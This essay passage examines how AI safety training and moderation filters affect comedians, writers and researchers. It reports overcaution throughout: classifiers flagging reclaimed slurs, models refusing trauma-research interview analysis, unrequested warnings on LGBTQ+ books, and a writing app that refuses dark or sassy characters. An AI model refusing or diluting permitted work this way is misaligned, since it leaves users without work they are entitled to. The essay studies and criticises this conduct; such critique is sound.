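The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect missing context rather than poor judgment, as Mirowski and colleagues would predict, so describing the context might help.

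When Chance and Chang gave the systems fuller definitions, four performed better and two performed worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient rather than better at telling the two apart.

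The harm from such errors is clearest in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), where researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44 percent of requests on average, mostly because the descriptions were too graphic. The n-word "almost guaranteed refusal", even when the speaker meant nothing derogatory and the researchers had told the models they were asking as researchers. The study did not include interviews from other groups for comparison. Still, people describing their own lives in their own dialect closely resemble the speakers Mirowski and colleagues worry about.

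### Looser rules since 2025

Developers have relaxed some of their rules since the comedians' workshops. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that its moderation would prioritize "intellectual freedom", and later said that GPT-5 would refuse fewer requests. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, checked this by asking models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost all topics. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across the systems they tested. Without any announcement, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in September.

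Refusals have become even rarer when users only want to discuss a sensitive work. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six models with 40,800 questions about 400 books. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, a quarter of those for LGBTQ+ themes. The models refused 30 times, but they added warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often to answers about the challenged books. A reader still gets an answer, but a gay comedian might not enjoy a tool that attaches a warning to their subject.

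Neither result is much evidence about comedy, because repeating an encyclopedia or describing a novel is a much safer task than writing a new joke about a group. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4, both released in mid-2025, still showed gaps when Kim and colleagues asked them for jokes. A filter can also be stricter than its published policy. The policy for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for characteristics such as race. As Chance and Chang point out, a reclaimed slur should pass under that definition, yet the system flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word at a high rate.

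Refusal rates can also differ by topic within one model. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on 29 sensitive survey questions. The refusal rate was highest on questions about LGBTQ+ people, at 42 percent, compared with 22 percent on gender equality. When the models did answer the LGBTQ+ questions, they were reasonably accurate, so ignorance doesn't explain the refusals. Several versions from earlier stages of training also left many questions unanswered, but without the same gap between sensitive questions and others. That points to safety training as the cause, though only a handful of the questions concerned LGBTQ+ people.

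### Characters who have to be nice

A model can also comply with a request and still remove what the writer wanted. In Mirowski and colleagues' writing sessions with Fabula, published in 2026, a performer tried to make a mother evil and said that the app "refused to make it evil". A comedian and playwright with ties to Kazakhstan wanted a sassy character like the older Central Asian women she knew, but the app "kept trying to make it very bland". She put this down to a fear of offending.

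The playwright may be right about safety training, but stereotyped training data would have the same effect. Other writers in the sessions found that the app made women timid, gentle or loving by default and gave men high status. A model that has mostly learned about kind mothers will drift back to a kind mother even without safety training. The women the playwright knows are missing from the play in either case, but the writers could not tell which cause was responsible, and Mirowski and colleagues did not run the same requests on a model without safety training.

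Stories about queer characters show a related narrowing. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had four models write about people in five everyday social settings where identity should not matter. The stories about queer characters covered noticeably different topics from the others, and human readers could more easily tell whom they were about. One Fabula writer got what they called "a lovely narrative" in which Pinocchio comes out as non-binary, so the app does not always avoid the subject. But it may be harder to get a queer character in a story about something else, such as a burglary.

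## Would aligning models with particular communities help?

Mirowski and colleagues attribute many of the comedians' complaints to global value alignment, which means training one model on one set of values meant to suit all users. They would rather adapt models to particular communities, an approach they call community-based value alignment.

### The trouble with "helpful, honest and harmless"

The Anthropic researchers who described these aims in 2021 chose them because they seemed to cover most of what people want from an assistant. The researchers discussed how the aims might conflict with one another but, according to Mirowski and colleagues, not how societies might disagree about what each aim requires. A joke about a god may be harmless in one country and a crime in another, and a model trained on pooled ratings learns whichever view most raters share.

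The comedians' paper also argues that the aims are poorly suited to creative work. It cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who observe that creative writing often becomes original by breaking rules, whereas a system that answers factual questions should follow them. Mirowski and colleagues add that a creative writer may not want an "honest" assistant. This objection is weaker, because a model that writes lies for a character isn't deceiving the writer who asked for them. Harmlessness causes more trouble, since nearly all the refusals the comedians described were attempts to avoid offense or harm.

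Mirowski and colleagues also object to the training method, because the people who rate answers may not represent the range of users and the training ignores who will perform a joke and for whom. They call the three aims a Western approach, but support this with citations rather than an argument. People in most places presumably want help and truthful answers. They differ more over what counts as harm, and that difference is enough to support the authors' case.

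### From agreement to a model

In the proposal, a community first agrees on its values and on what language is acceptable, perhaps through a democratic process. Members then supply writing and feedback, and someone uses these to train or fine-tune a model. Mirowski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the technical means were readily available, since companies let customers fine-tune their commercial models and anyone could download open ones. They thought the hard part was collecting and curating the data responsibly. Finally, the community answers for how its members use the model. Mirowski and colleagues don't specify how this accountability would work, and they assume that comedians share some values, such as not harming or losing the audience.

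They also mention a simpler version, which skips the agreement and trains the model only on members' data and feedback. The two versions could produce quite different models. Comedians on a circuit might agree that jokes about wives are tired but keep telling them, and a model trained on recordings of their shows would produce those jokes too.

The paper ends with three recommendations:

- Artists' communities should help build models aligned with the intended audience rather than with everyone.
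- Developers should give models the relational context, for instance by describing where a text will be used, and let artists decide how to moderate the output.
- Comedians should take control of the tools and of how training data is gathered, and should be able to see where the data came from.

Only the first of these requires a separate model. A developer could implement much of the second with a settings page, and one comedian asked that performers set the filters themselves.

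The first recommendation also does not account for the difference between artists and their audiences. The Fabula team interviewed a literature professor who said that a South Asian writer working in English may be writing for either South Asian or American readers, and that the American market expects more minimal language. A model aligned with the writer's own community might suit a book for South Asian readers but not one for American readers.

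### An illustration with two jokes

Suppose a hundred people rate two jokes from 1 to 5. Eighty give joke A a 4 and joke B a 3. The other twenty give A a 2 and B a 5.

| What people get | Rating by the eighty | Rating by the twenty | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Joke B for everyone | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Each group's favorite | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |

A developer who trains one model on the average will favor joke A. If the developer trains one model per group instead, the twenty get joke B, the mean rises to 4.2, and the majority is no worse off.

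The example assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group, that one person's 5 means as much as another's, that a second model costs nothing, that joke B hurts nobody outside the group that likes it, and that the twenty agree. Suppose ten of them share the majority's taste. Joke B still has the higher average within their group, 4 to 3, so their community's model tells it, and those ten hear a joke they rate 3 instead of one they rate 4. The advantage of having two models shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2. A community's model also averages its members' ratings, so it can go against the preferences of a minority within that community.

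The improvement also comes entirely from telling different people different jokes. A single model that knew its audience's taste could reach 4.2 as well.

### Can a model learn a community's taste?

Raters can choose joke B only if somebody shows it to them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that the usual way of collecting ratings often fails to offer such alternatives. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday requests. The answers leaned toward religion and tradition, secular reasoning, self-expression, or economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, which covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

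The researchers then tried to tune two models toward each of these values. The tuned versions beat the originals only slightly more often than chance when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. They won about 70 to 90 percent of the time when the candidates came from a single model asked to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. So a community that rates four similar, bland jokes will teach a model very little, even if it chooses its raters carefully. The result shows that models can learn these values, but not that a real community would like the outcome, because GPT-4o picked the preferred answers and judged the winners.

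In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested something closer to the authors' idea of a community. They gave 17 models descriptions of 6,919 Reddit forums and asked which of several comments each forum would prefer. The best model was right about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing, since there were four options on average. Accuracy was lower for small forums than for popular ones, which is a problem for a proposal meant to help minorities. Models did better with raw conversations than with a summary.

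Reddit votes are a rough measure of a community's values. Newer models than the ones tested, such as GPT-4o and Grok 4, may also do better. The test mostly measured what a model can infer from a description, whereas Mirowski and colleagues want to train on members' own data. In another task, GPT-4o matched a set of votes to the right forum 84 percent of the time, but it did nearly as well without seeing the votes, so it had probably recognized the topic rather than the community's taste. The comedian who switched to Indian languages had a similar problem, and said the model "was not truly embedding itself into the culture".

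A single model can also be used to estimate how different audiences would react. Veale (2026), in *Side-Splitter*, describes a joke generator in which GPT-4.1 rates how offensive each joke would be to a supporter of its topic and to a critic. The program keeps only jokes whose two ratings differ by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale. Of 5,000 jokes it kept, fewer than 5 percent were rated more offensive to critics than to supporters, so most of the jokes mock their topic. Veale attributes this to the joke formats, which work best for deflating powerful figures and common views, and suggests changing the topic to please the other side. The ratings are GPT-4.1's estimates, and real supporters and critics might laugh at different things.

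### Artists and the Persian Gulf

Mirowski came closest to trying out community control in a study of image generators led by Rida Qadri of Google Research. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) brought together three artists with ties to the Persian Gulf region and three experts on its art: a museum curator, an art historian and an architectural historian. After a first workshop, the artists experimented with tools such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and could consult the experts. The group then discussed the results in a second workshop. The project lasted eight weeks (Qadri, Mirowski and Denton, 2025, *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds*).

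One artist found existing image collections of Iranian women too limited and trained three models. The first learned from Instagram photographs, the second from old photographs in an archive of women's lives under the Qajar dynasty, which ruled Iran until 1925, and the third from traditional Iranian paintings. The artist then linked the models in a loop to develop a single character. After discussing with the curator whom Instagram leaves out, the artist had added the archive to compensate. An individual can therefore change what a model depicts by choosing its training data, without a large company's resources.

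Another artist put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into images of historical carpets and ceramics. The lettering blended into the weave, but it was gibberish. Image generators of the time garbled text generally, not just Persian. The flaw mattered more here because it made the protest unreadable. The gibberish reminded the curator of nineteenth-century Orientalist painters, who filled in their carpets with squiggles. The artist considered using the flaw deliberately to comment on that history.

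The participants disagreed about who should have access to the data. The artist with the three models imagined a shared library like Wikipedia, where anyone could add missing material and correct mistakes. The art historian was uncomfortable with AI learning everything about Iran and said that "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". The historian and another artist discussed archives that only certain people could use, so that a community's knowledge would not serve the institutions that had marginalized it. Such archives protect the community better, but they leave popular models as they are. An open library would probably do more to correct how those models depict Iranians.

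The researchers recruited the study's six participants through their own networks, and some participants became co-authors. The study supports the recommendation about data more than the one about values, because each artist pursued a personal project and the group never had to agree on norms. In *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds* (Mirowski and Qadri, 2025), an essay marked as personal opinion, the two lead researchers nevertheless write that communities of users can actively reshape AI to suit their cultures. They also want developers to consult critics and curators, since artists are only some of the people who receive a work. *AIAI: Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity*, a separate project with Indigenous artists, teachers and community leaders from four South American countries, went from trying Midjourney in 2023 to designing its own tool, based on Stable Diffusion,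 in 2024.

### Who decides, and who pays?

Nationality doesn't determine who can speak for a community. In every country that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, many people preferred traditional answers and many preferred secular ones, so a model for "Indian values" would have to favor one group. Smaller groups have the same problem, as when six people disagreed over the archive. Mirowski and colleagues warn about one community imposing its values on another, but a few organizers could also impose theirs on the rest of their own group. The proposal has no rule for choosing representatives or for handling members who disagree with them.

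Preventing harm is harder still, and the authors acknowledge that leaving this to a smaller community carries risks. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes models adapted to Russian and Ukrainian communities during the war. One method was to tell the model that it was a Russian military blogger with a pro-Russian perspective. The model's framing of events in Bucha, where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians, and in Mariupol stayed close to the pattern that human annotators had recorded. A community's norms can include partisanship about atrocities, and a well-aligned model will reproduce it. Developers could keep some limits for every model and leave the rest to communities, but they would then have to decide for everyone which jokes are hateful, which is the judgment the comedians objected to.

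The comedians also disagreed about whether better imitation would be an improvement. One complained that there were "not enough black voices" in the training data to produce an accurate one. Another asked whether AI should be able to replicate a Black comedic voice at all, and thought this would quickly become cultural appropriation. Much depends on who uses the model, since Black comedians could use it to draft their own material, but a studio could use it to avoid hiring them. Community control of the data would help, because the community could refuse to let the studio use it.

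But a comedian's voice is also personal, and a community has no obvious right to give it away. Participants mentioned Sarah Silverman, who was suing over the use of her work as training data, and one said it was unethical that anyone could now request jokes in her style. Fine-tuning makes this worry more pressing because fine-tuned models can imitate individual authors so well. Some comedians suggested paid licenses, as in music, where it is easier to track who used what. Others admitted that the models would work less well without copyrighted material.

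Good feedback is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At those rates, ten hours of work from each of a hundred members would cost $28,000 to $90,000, not including the cost of training and maintaining a model. That is trivial for Meta, where most of these researchers worked, but a lot for a fringe theatre company. Better general models appear often, and the community might have to pay again when one does. A technology company could pay instead, but the community would then depend on the kind of company it wanted to be independent of.

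### What Fabula's writers could change

Fabula gave Mirowski and some of the same colleagues a chance to act on the recommendations, since they worked for the company that makes Gemini. They used Gemini without fine-tuning it, to avoid reinforcing Western bias. This keeps the developers' own taste out of the model, but it also keeps out the taste of any community, and the comedians' paper had recommended adapting models to community tastes.

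In response to writers' comments, Fabula's developers added a chat window, buttons to lock or delete parts of a plan, separate formats for stage and screen, and feedback on a writer's own script. They also made the illustrations optional. These changes affect how a writer works with Fabula and how a script looks. The developers made no comparable fix for writers whose characters came out white by default or whose female characters came out timid. They attribute much of this "cultural flatness" to general-purpose models, and write that changing a massive model's "entire underlying structure" is often infeasible.

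That is believable if it means rebuilding Gemini for one experimental app, but it is a less convincing reason not to fine-tune a smaller open model on material that a group of writers has chosen. People consulted about an app can change its buttons and prompts. To change the assumptions about people built into the model, they need their own model or a say in how the company trains its general one.

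Critics call consultation that doesn't affect the important decisions "participation washing", a term the Fabula paper takes from Mona Sloane and others. Mirowski and colleagues apply it to projects that use feedback only to improve a tool, without negotiating the values behind it. They say they instead used Fabula as a probe to bring out conflicts between developers and writers, which they regard as opportunities for debate rather than failures to fix.

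The charge of washing still partly fits, because the writers had no vote on the model and a debate doesn't commit the company to anything. But washing suggests concealment, and the authors published harsh criticism of their own product, including a playwright's remark that it was ideal for anyone who wanted "mediocre, sloppy content without having to pay". They also propose "bespoke Drama Managers" for different storytelling traditions as future work. Drama managers consist largely of prompts, so writers from those traditions could help write them without access to Gemini's training, though Gemini would still supply the characters.
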